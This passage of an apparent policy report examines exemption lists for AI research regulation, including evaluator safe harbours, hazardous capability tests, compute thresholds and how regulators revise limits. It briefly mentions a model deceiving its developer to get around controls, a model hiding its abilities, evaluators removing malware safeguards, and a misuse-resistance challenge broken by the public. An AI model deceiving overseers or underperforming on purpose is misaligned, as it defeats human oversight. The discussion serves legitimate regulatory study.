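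Governments have done less. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That policy doesn't clearly cover someone testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour, and pointed out that few companies had kept a 2023 pledge to encourage outsiders to find flaws.

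The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), makes a narrower exception. It defines a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights have no such exception, so either would count even during a test.

### What a regulator's permission would not settle

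An exemption from licensing would not change an evaluator's contract with the company that runs the model, so the company could still close the evaluator's account or sue. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They concluded that research into how easily users can break a model's safeguards would be prohibited, whether or not it counted as red-teaming. OpenAI's terms also required its approval for national security uses, but they found no direct link for requesting it. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

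Downloading a model avoids the risk of losing an account, but some contractual restrictions still apply. Llama 2's licence, for instance, ended a user's right to the model if its outputs were used in intellectual property litigation.

Other laws would still apply. In the United States, companies can sue over unauthorised access to a computer or for getting around technical protections on copyrighted work. A company can promise not to sue, but it can't protect a researcher from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model to produce certain images can be a crime in some places, even for a test.

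A regulator could deal with part of this by requiring any company it licenses to train a large model not to penalise people who evaluate the model within the terms of the exemption list. That would give every qualifying evaluator the protection that the European code offers to selected ones, and companies could not withdraw it by rewriting their terms. Criminal law would need separate changes.

### When the test itself is hazardous

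An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have to write down what a weapon-maker would need to know. The questions and reference answers can then be dangerous even if the model fails the test. The European code allows developers to use proxy evaluations, which test similar skills without classified material. OpenAI runs a biology testing programme only for accepted applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

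Secrecy makes results harder to check, and a confidentiality agreement controlled by the developer could stop an evaluator from publishing embarrassing results. A better rule for exempt work would restrict the dangerous questions and answers but let evaluators publish the scores and an outline of their methods.

If a developer trains a model on a test's questions, the model's score rises and the test no longer measures much. Evaluators often put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. The European code counts respecting these strings as part of rigorous evaluation. It also bars developers from training on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' test runs without permission.

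The larger worry with evaluations of dangerous abilities is that someone could use them to train a model to have those abilities. For example, a set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring is almost everything a developer needs to make a model better at hacking through reinforcement learning.

In cybersecurity tests, evaluators sometimes deliberately reduce or remove the controls that stop a model from writing malware, to elicit what it can do, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported incidents arising from such evaluations, and external testing later resumed with new controls. An agent with network access can cause harm during a test, before anyone has published or copied anything.

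Evaluators also have to store the models they alter. The European code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption drifts with each open-weight release. It would also be a poor rule for altered models, since a model with ordinary general abilities may have become unusually good at one dangerous task.

### How one test suite drifts

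Suppose a university publishes a test suite in mid-2025. The model being tested gets the code of 200 widely used programs and has to find an unknown flaw in each and write a working attack. A model that isn't capable enough will produce some broken code and get a low score. An official who saw those results might reasonably exempt the suite.

The same instructions might produce different results in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. The institute calls this ability unprecedented and says the cheapest runs cost under $50. At $50 each, five runs on each of the 200 programs would cost $50,000. The university could end up with working attacks on software that millions of people use.

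Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only about half a year, so a laboratory may fairly soon be able to get similar results from a downloaded model, with no developer watching for misuse.

Existing safe harbours fit this case badly because they mainly concern flaws in the AI model, while the flaws here are in other companies' software. HackerOne's safe harbour would not cover an evaluator whose agent attacked someone else's system. The university would also have to tell the makers of up to 200 programs about the flaws and keep the attacks secret while the makers fixed them.

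A multiple-choice test drifts much less than an open-ended one, because even a very capable model can only match or miss an existing answer key. In an open-ended test, the model may produce something that nobody knew before. An exemption entry based on this distinction is more useful than one that lists approved test suites, because it doesn't depend on how capable models were when an official reviewed the suites.

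### A sample entry

The entry below uses that distinction, along with an annex of hazardous subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattack.

| Level | Work covered |
|---|---|
| Exempt | Tests with a published answer key, in any subject, and open-ended tests outside the hazardous subjects. The model must be one the public can already use, with its weights and safeguards unchanged. |
| Notify | Open-ended tests of such a model in a hazardous subject. Further training of up to 10^20 FLOP to draw out an ability in any other subject. Studies in which people attempt a harmless task with a model's help. |
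| Licence | Further training in a hazardous subject. Removal of safeguards. Studies in which people attempt a hazardous task. Any evaluation not covered above. |

Two conditions apply at every level. Nobody may use the test material or outputs to train a model, except as part of the evaluation itself. An evaluator who gets unexpectedly dangerous results must stop testing, secure the results and tell the regulator.

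The university would have had to notify the regulator about its hacking suite even in 2025, when the results might have been harmless. This would have meant some unnecessary paperwork, but the regulator would have known about the suite before models became good at it. In 2026 the first working attack would trigger the duty to stop.

A student runs a public multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects on an open-weight model. The work is exempt, including any biology questions, because the answers are already public. If the model writes out its reasoning and reveals something dangerous, the student has to stop and report it.

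Suppose a laboratory suspects that a 70-billion-parameter model is hiding its ability in mathematics. It trains the model further on 10 million tokens of solved problems and tests it again. The laboratory must give notification of this work. If it used examples of cyberattacks instead, it would need a licence, even though the training would use the same 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

In a hypothetical study, researchers ask 200 people to plan a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Half of them, chosen at random, may use an AI model, and the rest may use only a search engine. If 60 people in the first group succeed and 45 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The study needs notification, and probably separate approval from a research ethics committee. If the researchers also presented the chatbot as a person, they could breach the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, which restrict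 such impersonation, according to Davidson and colleagues. A version that used a dangerous procedure would need a licence.

This entry imposes the longest wait on the tests regulators most need, those that push a model as far as it will go in a dangerous subject. If the regulator took the 90 working days that Australia allows for contained gene technology work, approval could arrive more than four months after a model's release, when its successor might already be out. A regulator could avoid this delay by licensing an organisation with secure facilities to run a whole programme of tests, rather than requiring a new licence for each model.

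## Who decides that a project is exempt, and can anyone check?

An exemption list only works if somebody compares each project with the list. That could be the researcher, a committee at the researcher's institution, the developer in a signed statement to the regulator, or the regulator's officials.

| Who decides | Cost | Delay before work starts | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher, alone | A few minutes | None | Misreading an entry, with nobody to notice |
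| An institutional committee, which keeps a record | Several people's time for each project | Until the committee has made its assessment | Committees disagree about similar projects |
| The developer, who certifies to the regulator | Legal advice, and perhaps testing | None after filing | Overconfidence about a model that doesn't exist yet |
| The regulator, in advance | Officials' time for every project | Weeks or months | Harmless work waits in a queue |

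Australia lets researchers decide whether their gene technology work is exempt. This is reasonable when an entry on the exemption list depends on something easy to check, such as the size of a vessel or a training run. Some universities still want to be told about exempt work. According to UNE's *Determine 'Dealing' in relation to a GMO*, anyone at the University of New England who wants to work with a GMO must work out which tier applies and then fill in a form, even though all the university's current work is exempt or notifiable.

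Mistakes can stay hidden if no one checks. Judicial Watch's *NIH Lab Incident Reports* (2022) includes an October 2020 email in which the University of Central Florida told NIH that a company in its business incubator had done non-exempt research on recombinant DNA or RNA without the biosafety committee's approval.

Advance confirmation, which the EU will require for gene-edited plants, should catch more of these errors, but it takes a lot of work. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) shows that Australia's regulator issued 44 licences that year and received notice of 751 low-risk projects. Confirming those projects in advance as well would have meant about 18 times as many decisions, before counting any exempt work. An AI regulator could instead offer rulings on request to researchers who are unsure whether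 their projects are exempt.

### How well do institutional committees work?

Since 1976, NIH has required the institutions it funds to have biosafety committees. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that each committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution with any federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow NIH's guidelines for all such research, including privately funded projects.

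The committee at UNSW, a university in Sydney, has at least six members, including scientists, a biosafety coordinator and a layperson from outside the university. According to UNSW's *Regulated Biological Materials Research Procedure* (2025), members with a conflict of interest must leave the discussion, and the committee must decide by consensus. The committee also inspects most certified facilities every year. But a senior university official appoints the members and can dismiss them at any time. A committee like this knows the laboratories well, though its members may find it awkward to hold up a colleague's project.

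For a notifiable project, the committee writes a record of its assessment. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Report an NLRD* tells researchers not to start until they have received that record. If six members each spent an hour on a proposal, the 751 projects would have taken about 4,500 hours, or between two and three full-time jobs across the country. That is a small workload for a national system, but AI laboratories may start far more projects.

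There seems to be no published study of how consistently biosafety committees classify the same project. The closest evidence comes from committees that review research on people. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, describe an English programme that sends one project to several committees and compares the minutes. They propose a consistency score:

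consistency = number of top themes / total number of themes the committees raised

In the United States, *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* found that reviewers disagreed fundamentally about the risks of research that uses only existing data. One participant thought conservative institutions might see more than minimal risk in a database study that others would consider minimal risk. Such judgements can decide whether a study is exempt. Before relying on committees, an AI regulator could repeat the English exercise by sending the same borderline project to 20 of them and counting how many called it exempt.

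Committees also depend on what applicants tell them. *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* reports that American biosafety committees sometimes have trouble getting the information they need to assess clinical trials.

In 2024–25 Australia's Office of the Gene Technology Regulator identified only six cases in which organisations had not run notifiable projects as required, and all six organisations corrected the problem. It also made 87 findings against 18 certified facilities, 70 of which concerned the buildings or the way people worked in them. These figures don't measure how often a committee puts a project in the wrong tier. Inspectors made 128 monitoring visits, and there were 2,309 certified facilities, so at that rate the average facility would be visited about once every 18 years. There are no comparable figures for exempt projects.

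### California's self-certified exemption

In 2024 California's legislature considered letting AI developers certify their own exemptions. SB 1047, introduced that February, would have put safety duties, but no licence requirement, on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The exemption would have spared developers some of these duties, such as writing a safety protocol and being able to shut the model down.

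The California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer also had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications to the model. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Earlier wording called the exemption a "positive safety determination" and required developers to consider whether they could make one. The April text made this optional.

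A developer could claim the exemption after training, based on tests, or before training, based on a comparison with another model. Before training, a new model qualified if it would score lower than a reference model on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that already had an exemption. Developers could therefore have used one well-tested model to exempt weaker models that nobody had tested. The developer had to explain the basis for a pre-training claim in a certificate signed under penalty of perjury.

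Under the bill, a developer that claimed the exemption mistakenly but in good faith would still have complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. But an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk, including one that another developer had already found in a comparable model.

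Under the bill, a developer that couldn't claim the exemption could still train a model if it took the required precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce was therefore partly wrong when it objected that developers were in a "perpetual catch-22", having to train a model to test it but unable to train it until they had decided it was exempt. The Chamber was right that predicting a new model's abilities is hard, especially for the leading company, which has no stronger model to compare it with.

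The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Chamber's objection in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, and proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee added that the bill was based on the assumption that models above the threshold were inherently risky, so exempting some of them completely made little sense. It also closed a loophole in a separate exemption for "derivative" models, under which a developer could have escaped most of the duties by copying its own model onto different hardware.

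LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists an amended version of SB 1047 dated 20 June, and the governor vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The exemption never took effect, so nobody knows how many developers would have claimed it wrongly.

Certification by comparison would suit small laboratories better than the companies SB 1047 was aimed at. A university training a model with 10^21 FLOP can nearly always point to a stronger public model that has caused no serious harm. But threatening a doctoral student with a perjury charge would be excessive, and a signed statement from the institution would probably be enough.

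### What can a regulator verify?

Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100 chips. A cluster that size is enough to develop many new training methods. A regulator therefore can't expect to find every laboratory that has misread the list or never looked at it.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on some AI research. Many would be excessive for exempt work.

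| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Channels for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants |
| Organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | Record-keeping, signed statements, code review, resident auditors |
| Chips that the authorities know about | 5 | Review of training methods and data, limits on which models may run |
| The spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Security for algorithms and for AI models able to do AI research |

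Record-keeping is the best fit for a declared laboratory doing exempt work. The laboratory would keep notes, code changes and computing logs, and hand over a selection when an inspector asked. Scher considers this easier to accept than having auditors on site, but weaker as evidence. Another option that takes few resources is for five or more employees from different parts of an organisation to sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. Scher doubts that this would work against a highly capable adversary.

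Researchers could also register their plans in advance. In Scher's view this mainly prevents accidents, and it makes later excuses harder to believe. If restricted work goes ahead anyway, either the officials classified the plan wrongly or the researchers got around the registration process. But registering every plan would bring back much of the paperwork that an exemption removes, so it makes more sense for the notification tier.

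Automated code review might eventually reduce the burden. An AI model would read a laboratory's code and report only possible violations, keeping the rest of the code confidential. The regulator would have to be sure that the review took place every time and that the reviewing model was competent and hard to fool. Scher also lists resident auditors, monitoring software on staff computers and secure workrooms for declared organisations. Any of these would be a heavier burden for a small university group than applying for a licence.

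Whistleblowing needs no special equipment and can expose laboratories that haven't declared themselves. Scher bases the idea on an American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rules may also change behaviour even if nobody can fully enforce them. Scher guesses that an international ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

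For most exempt projects, it would be enough for the researcher to decide, save a dated record and accept an occasional inspection. Committees are more useful where an entry on the exemption list requires judgement, for example about whether an experiment is likely to weaken a model's safeguards.

### When an exempt project changes

The sample entry for interpretability research lets a group retrain a listed open-weight model with up to 10^20 FLOP per project. Suppose a university group retrains a 12-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens, which takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the project is exempt. The results are promising, and a student wants to continue for another 500 million tokens, which would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The project would pass the limit after 333 million of the extra tokens. Eight H100s running at 10^15 FLOP a second each could reach that point in less than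 an hour and a half of further training.

The student has to notice when a new plan would exceed the limit, because nobody else may know about the plan yet. The head of the group should make sure that students know the limit, and the training software can be set to stop before it. The group must then get a licence before going further. A yearly check would come far too late. The University of North Texas at Dallas' *Annual IBC Registration Review*, for example, is a form for reporting changes to a project's staff, facilities or procedures in the past 12 months. New procedures require a new registration.

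Suppose that, before the group extends the training, a routine test shows that the retrained model has become much better at attacking software. The project is still within its compute limit, but the risk has changed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Training this model on that many tokens would use about 1/7,000 of the compute limit. The entry therefore needs a stop-and-notify condition like the one in the sample entry for evaluations.

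SB 1047's 30-day deadline would be too long here, because in that time the same eight chips could do about 200 times as much computation as the entry allows. UNSW requires researchers to report unexpected adverse events within 24 hours, which would be a better model.

The group would also need permission to keep the retrained model while it waited for instructions, because otherwise reporting the result would mean admitting to a continuing offence. In a similar situation under Australian law, people who discover that they have an unlicensed GMO can get a temporary licence, for up to 12 months, to dispose of it safely. An AI regulator might want to test the model before the group deleted it.

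| Stage | What the group must do | Record that shows good faith |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | Check the entry | Dated copy of the entry, model version and calculation |
| Before the extension | Get a licence | Revised calculation, and a log that ends below the limit |
| After the dangerous result | Stop at once and notify within 24 hours | Test results, time of stopping and list of everyone with a copy of the weights |

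The group should keep the first record unchanged and write a new one when its plans change. Under the same rule in Australia, nobody can alter a committee's record of assessment, and researchers who want to change their work must apply for a new one. An inspector can then compare what the researchers intended with what they did.

Good records also prevent mistakes. In 2024–25 the University of Queensland reported that people without the required training had handled organisms covered by one of its licences. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator found no additional risk, but thought missing labels and a poor inventory might have contributed to the mistake. An unlabelled folder of model weights could lead to the same kind of mistake.

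The regulator treated this as a problem to fix with better procedures, in keeping with what it calls "cooperative compliance", and opened no formal investigations that year. It learned of the breaches under at least three of the nine licences because the organisations reported themselves. Heavy penalties for honest errors would probably discourage such reports.

### Why ask for reports on exempt work?

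Without reports, a regulator doesn't know who relies on an exemption, so Australia had to ask the public who used its exclusion for mutant organisms before repealing it. The country's public record does list notifiable projects.

Reports also make a clean safety record easier to interpret. If n similar projects have no incidents, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 projects and 0.4% for 751. This calculation assumes that laboratories report every incident and that the projects carry similar risks, so reports on last year's models may not help much in judging this year's.

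A short annual report from each institution would be enough for most exempt work. It could give the number of projects under each entry, the largest training run, the best score on a standard test and any project that had to stop or move to another tier. If the best scores rose each year while the largest run stayed the same size, the reports would show drift directly. A cluster of projects just below the limit would suggest that researchers were designing their work around it. The regulator could publish the totals without revealing anyone's unpublished ideas.

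## Who should revise the list, how often and on what evidence?

The numbers and model names on an exemption list for AI research would need changing more often than most legislatures amend a law. A legislature can leave those changes to a regulator and keep control of the criteria. The European Union did this for a compute threshold in its AI Act, but the European Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026. California's legislature considered granting a similar power but dropped the idea.

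### Powers to revise a compute threshold

Neither law contains an exemption list. But developers below each threshold escape certain duties, so raising it works much like widening an exemption.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments in the Council object. They have three months to object, and under *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation* either can extend that by another three. The Commission has had this power since 1 August 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. The power renews every five years in the same way as the Commission's power over the criteria for gene-edited plants.

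The words "when necessary" set no deadline, and almost two years later, in the official text of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and other experts also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

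An early California Assembly analysis of SB 53, California's law on the largest AI developers, describes a version that let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among the changes meant to address opposition to the bill. The Department of Technology now recommends changes instead, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the legislature must adopt any change. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, with more due every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

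*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the department to consider several practical points, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether outsiders can verify this, and how simple the definitions are to apply. These would be good tests for any entry on an exemption list.

The main criterion in both laws would suit an exemption list less well. The EU threshold has to reflect the state of the art, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that "frontier developer" should cover developers at the frontier. As the largest training runs grow, both criteria favour a higher threshold, whether or not the newly exempt models are safe. The legislature should instead describe what exempt models must not be able to do, and let the regulator set the threshold accordingly.

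### Is American rulemaking too slow?

A federal regulator in the United States would normally have to use notice-and-comment rulemaking, which means publishing a proposed rule, inviting comments and answering them before issuing the final version. Mark and Scher think this is too slow for AI. A White House office can take up to 90 days to review an important proposal. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 if the rule is complex, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final text. With 60 days for comments, these steps take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments.

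A separate law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires an agency to get approval before it asks ten or more people the same questions. Mark and Scher say this takes 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. A regulator that wanted an annual report from every laboratory doing exempt work would need this approval, and might need it again when the questions changed.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from all these requirements. Without an exemption, the agency could still skip public comment for "good cause", for example in an emergency. An appeals court accepted this justification for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates on security grounds, issued more than a year after the September 2001 attacks. But courts interpret the exception narrowly. One blocked a federal mask mandate on public transport because the health agency had used the exception improperly.

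Skipping public comment might save less time than it seems. Australia's 2019 revision took about 30 months from the discussion paper to the registered regulations, and the two public consultations took only about five of those months. A regulator can also learn from comments who depends on an entry before removing it. An American agency that skips public comment still has to give adequate reasons for its rule, or a court may strike it down, as one did with the exemptions for modified plants. Collecting evidence all year would probably save more time than shortening the comment period, because the regulator could propose a change soon after it becomes necessary.

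### What delay costs

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a fixed limit grows in effect by a factor of g^t during a delay of t years. The table applies this formula to some existing procedures. The EU and US rows count only formal steps, while the other two rows cover the time from the first public document to the first changes taking effect.

| Procedure | Time | Growth at g = 3 | Growth at g = 10 |
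|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, longest period for objections | 6 months | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| US reviews, with 60 days for comments | 240 days | 2.1-fold | 4.5-fold |
| NIH's rules on gene drives | 14 months | 3.6-fold | 15-fold |
| Australia's 2019 revision | 3 years | 27-fold | 1,000-fold |

Whether this matters depends on what lies just above the limit. Under a limit of 10^22 FLOP, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would still need a licence after three years if efficiency improves threefold a year (g = 3), but would become exempt after about two and a half years if it improves tenfold a year (g = 10). If small models improve only twofold a year, as some experiments suggest, the effective limit would grow eightfold in three years.

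A regulator who expects to be slow can compensate by starting with a lower limit. Suppose it is willing to exempt any model that 10^22 FLOP could produce today, reviews the limit once a year and needs eight months to make a change. An outdated limit could then remain in force until 20 months after the last measurement. To stay within its own standard at g = 3, the regulator would have to start at

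10^22 / 3^(20/12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP

At g = 10 the starting limit would be 2.2 × 10^20. If each change took three years, as in Australia, the two starting limits would be 1.2 × 10^20 and 10^18. Researchers therefore also have a reason to want a fast regulator, because a slow one would have to require licences for more of their work from the first day.

### Ways to keep the list up to date

Regulators have several devices for revising a list, and each creates a problem of its own.

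| Device | What it fixes | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Review at fixed intervals | Officials can't forget the list | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Expiry unless renewed | Outdated entries disappear | Harmless work loses its exemption if renewal is late |
| Automatic formula | Changes don't wait for a decision | A wrong estimate does more damage every year |
| Trigger from a capability test | Changes follow evidence of danger | Tests can miss abilities |
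| Emergency suspension | The regulator can act within days | Research may stop because of a false alarm |
| Public petition | The regulator hears about harmless new work | Well-funded groups can file more petitions |
| Notice period | Researchers can finish or adapt their work | Risky work continues in the meantime |

The right interval for reviews depends on the entry. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years to review their whole treaty, but accept that the interval may need to be shorter. A compute limit needs review at least once a year. An entry that exempts open-weight models published before a set date needs review more often. If the regulator moved that date forward every quarter, always leaving three months to examine new releases, the newest exempt model would be three to six months old. Open-weight models already lag the frontier by three to seven months, so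 exempt research would be 6 to 13 months behind it.

American copyright law has put expiry dates on some exemptions for more than two decades. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, exempts certain uses, and each exemption lapses unless the Librarian grants it again. In 2012 the Librarian chose not to renew the exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones for use on another network. The exemption ended for phones bought after late January 2013, and Congress restored it in August 2014. Since the 2018 round, the Copyright Office has used a shorter process for renewals that nobody seriously opposes, so people who rely on those exemptions don't have to prove their case from scratch.

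The phone case shows how expiry can take an exemption away from people who still want it. An AI regulator could reduce this harm by moving expired entries to the notification tier. If a renewal came late, researchers would then have to do some paperwork but could keep working. A three-year term would be too long for a compute limit, but it might suit an entry for tests with published answer keys, because that entry drifts slowly.

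A formula could lower the limit each year without a new decision, but someone would have to choose g in advance. If the formula assumed 10 and the true figure was 3, the limit after three years would be 37 times stricter than intended. If it assumed 3 and the true figure was 10, the limit would be 37 times too lax. A formula would be safer if the regulator could override it by publishing a better estimate. The limit would then fall even if officials did nothing, whereas a fixed limit becomes more permissive over time.

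### Using licensed models as an early warning

A regulator can learn what exempt projects will soon be able to produce by testing larger models that already need a licence. Suppose it tests models trained with ten times the exempt limit. An exempt project could match them after about two years at g = 3, one year at g = 10 and seven months at g = 60. If one of these models fails a safety test, for instance by helping a novice with a dangerous procedure, the regulator has roughly that long to lower the limit. If revising the limit takes eight months, that would be fast enough at the first two rates but not at the third.

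The treaty draft would make such tests possible, because its technical body could test models from declared training runs and use the results to revise the thresholds. Only runs above 10^22 FLOP have to be declared, so the tests would mostly involve models somewhat larger than the exempt ones. Scher and colleagues also want the technical body to track new ways to get more out of existing models, because a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. The regulator should therefore retest some old models each year.

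A reassuring test result deserves less weight than an alarming one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an attempt to measure how well a system resisted misuse. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten test cases, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A regulator could lower a limit after one convincing demonstration of danger, but should want results from several independent groups before raising it.

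Petitions can supply a different kind of evidence. Under the treaty draft, researchers could ask officials to change the boundaries of restricted research, but the draft sets no deadline for a reply, so a laboratory with a harmless new technique might wait for years. A regulator could promise a decision within 90 days and publish its reasons, so that other laboratories with the same question wouldn't need to ask. But petitioners will mostly ask for more exemptions, because few people have a reason to argue that someone else's research should need a licence, so the regulator would have to look for dangerous entries itself.

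### Should removing an entry be quicker than adding one?

The treaty draft lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, immediately change a compute threshold, the permitted size of a chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. After 30 days, the change needs the approval of the treaty's governing body, the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

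Suppose the Director-General lowers the exempt limit from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP because someone has trained a dangerous small model. If one of the two countries objects, the old limit returns after a month, and a laboratory could wait until then. Scher and colleagues want the vetoes to stop overzealous officials from imposing pointless restrictions, but they could also block a necessary one.

The case for quick removal is that officials can reverse a mistaken suspension after researchers have lost some months, but nobody can recall the copies if a dangerous exemption lets someone train a harmful model and publish its weights. Because of drift, making additions and removals equally slow would also favour looser rules.

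However, a doctoral project can take four years, and few students would build one on an exemption that an official could end overnight. Industry groups in Australia have made the same complaint about giving the gene technology regulator more flexible powers. Officials also face lopsided incentives, since the public will blame them for an accident but probably won't notice research that never happened. If exemptions are much easier to remove than to add, the list could shrink after every scare and never recover, and some of the work lost would be safety research.

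A narrow, temporary suspension would meet most of these objections. The regulator could suspend an entry for up to 90 days, but only for the kind of work the evidence concerns, such as training small models on biological data. The exemption would return automatically unless the regulator had published its evidence and proposed a permanent change by then. A national regulator wouldn't need the agreement of two rival governments to do this. Additions and permanent removals would still follow the ordinary procedure.

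Researchers also need to know what happens to work in progress. The year that Australia usually allows would often be too long for AI. A laboratory with 16 H100 chips could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and so complete about 50 in a year. The regulator could let laboratories finish runs already under way, forbid new ones at the old limit, and give existing projects priority for licences. If the models themselves were dangerous, even a week might be too long, and the laboratory would have to stop at once and secure the weights.

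Finke takes a similar approach to the notice a country gives before leaving a treaty. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that a country could respond before a rival outside the treaty caught up. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, to allow time to remove the departing country's large chip clusters. Both base the notice period on how long a physical task takes, which is a better guide for AI than the year customary in gene technology.

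### Pressure on the reviewers

An exemption list would attract the kind of lobbying that the EU threshold and SB 53 did. University researchers would want fewer forms and higher limits, though those who study safety might care more about access to new models. Some safety advocates would oppose any increase in the limits. Finke expects companies to try to meet the conditions for a higher limit without regard to the purpose of those conditions, and thinks others might work to keep the limit low even after development had become safe.

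A fixed compute limit becomes looser as methods improve, so companies that want looser rules only have to delay a revision. Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty would resist short-term pressure to relax its thresholds because any change needs consensus. But lowering a threshold to offset better methods would need consensus too, so the same threshold could come to allow more capability than intended. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this drift, but a national law that regulated only training would lack them.

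The terms of reviewers' own jobs can also make them vulnerable to political pressure. In the treaty draft, the Director-General serves a four-year term and can serve a second. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a second term. A Director-General who wanted one might hesitate to lower a limit that either country wanted to keep. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

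Separating measurement from decisions would also help. One group could estimate g, test models near the limit and publish the results on a fixed date. The regulator would then have to change the list or explain publicly why it had not. Lobbyists could still influence the decision, but they would find it harder to hide the evidence. The measuring group would need people who understand current training methods, and many of those people work for AI companies or hope to. Publishing the test procedures and raw results, except for hazardous details, would let others check for bias.

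### When is it safe to raise a limit?

Most work on revising AI limits concerns how to tighten them, but Finke examines under what conditions countries should relax an international limit on training compute. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified which achievements would end the agreement. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave before the goal has been met.

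Finke grades possible conditions on how accurately they would show that the risk had fallen and how easily countries could verify that they had been met. The grades are Finke's own judgements.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | Low | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High |
| Countries set up a joint global AI project | Medium | High |
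| Safety research and other preparations make enough progress | High | Medium |

A fixed date for ending the limit is easy to verify but doesn't measure safety. Companies could spend the waiting time preparing to expand as soon as the limit ended, and lobbyists could organise around the date. If the limit's end depended on incidents instead, anyone willing to cause one could manipulate the outcome. A period without incidents under a strict limit would also be weak evidence that larger models would be safe.

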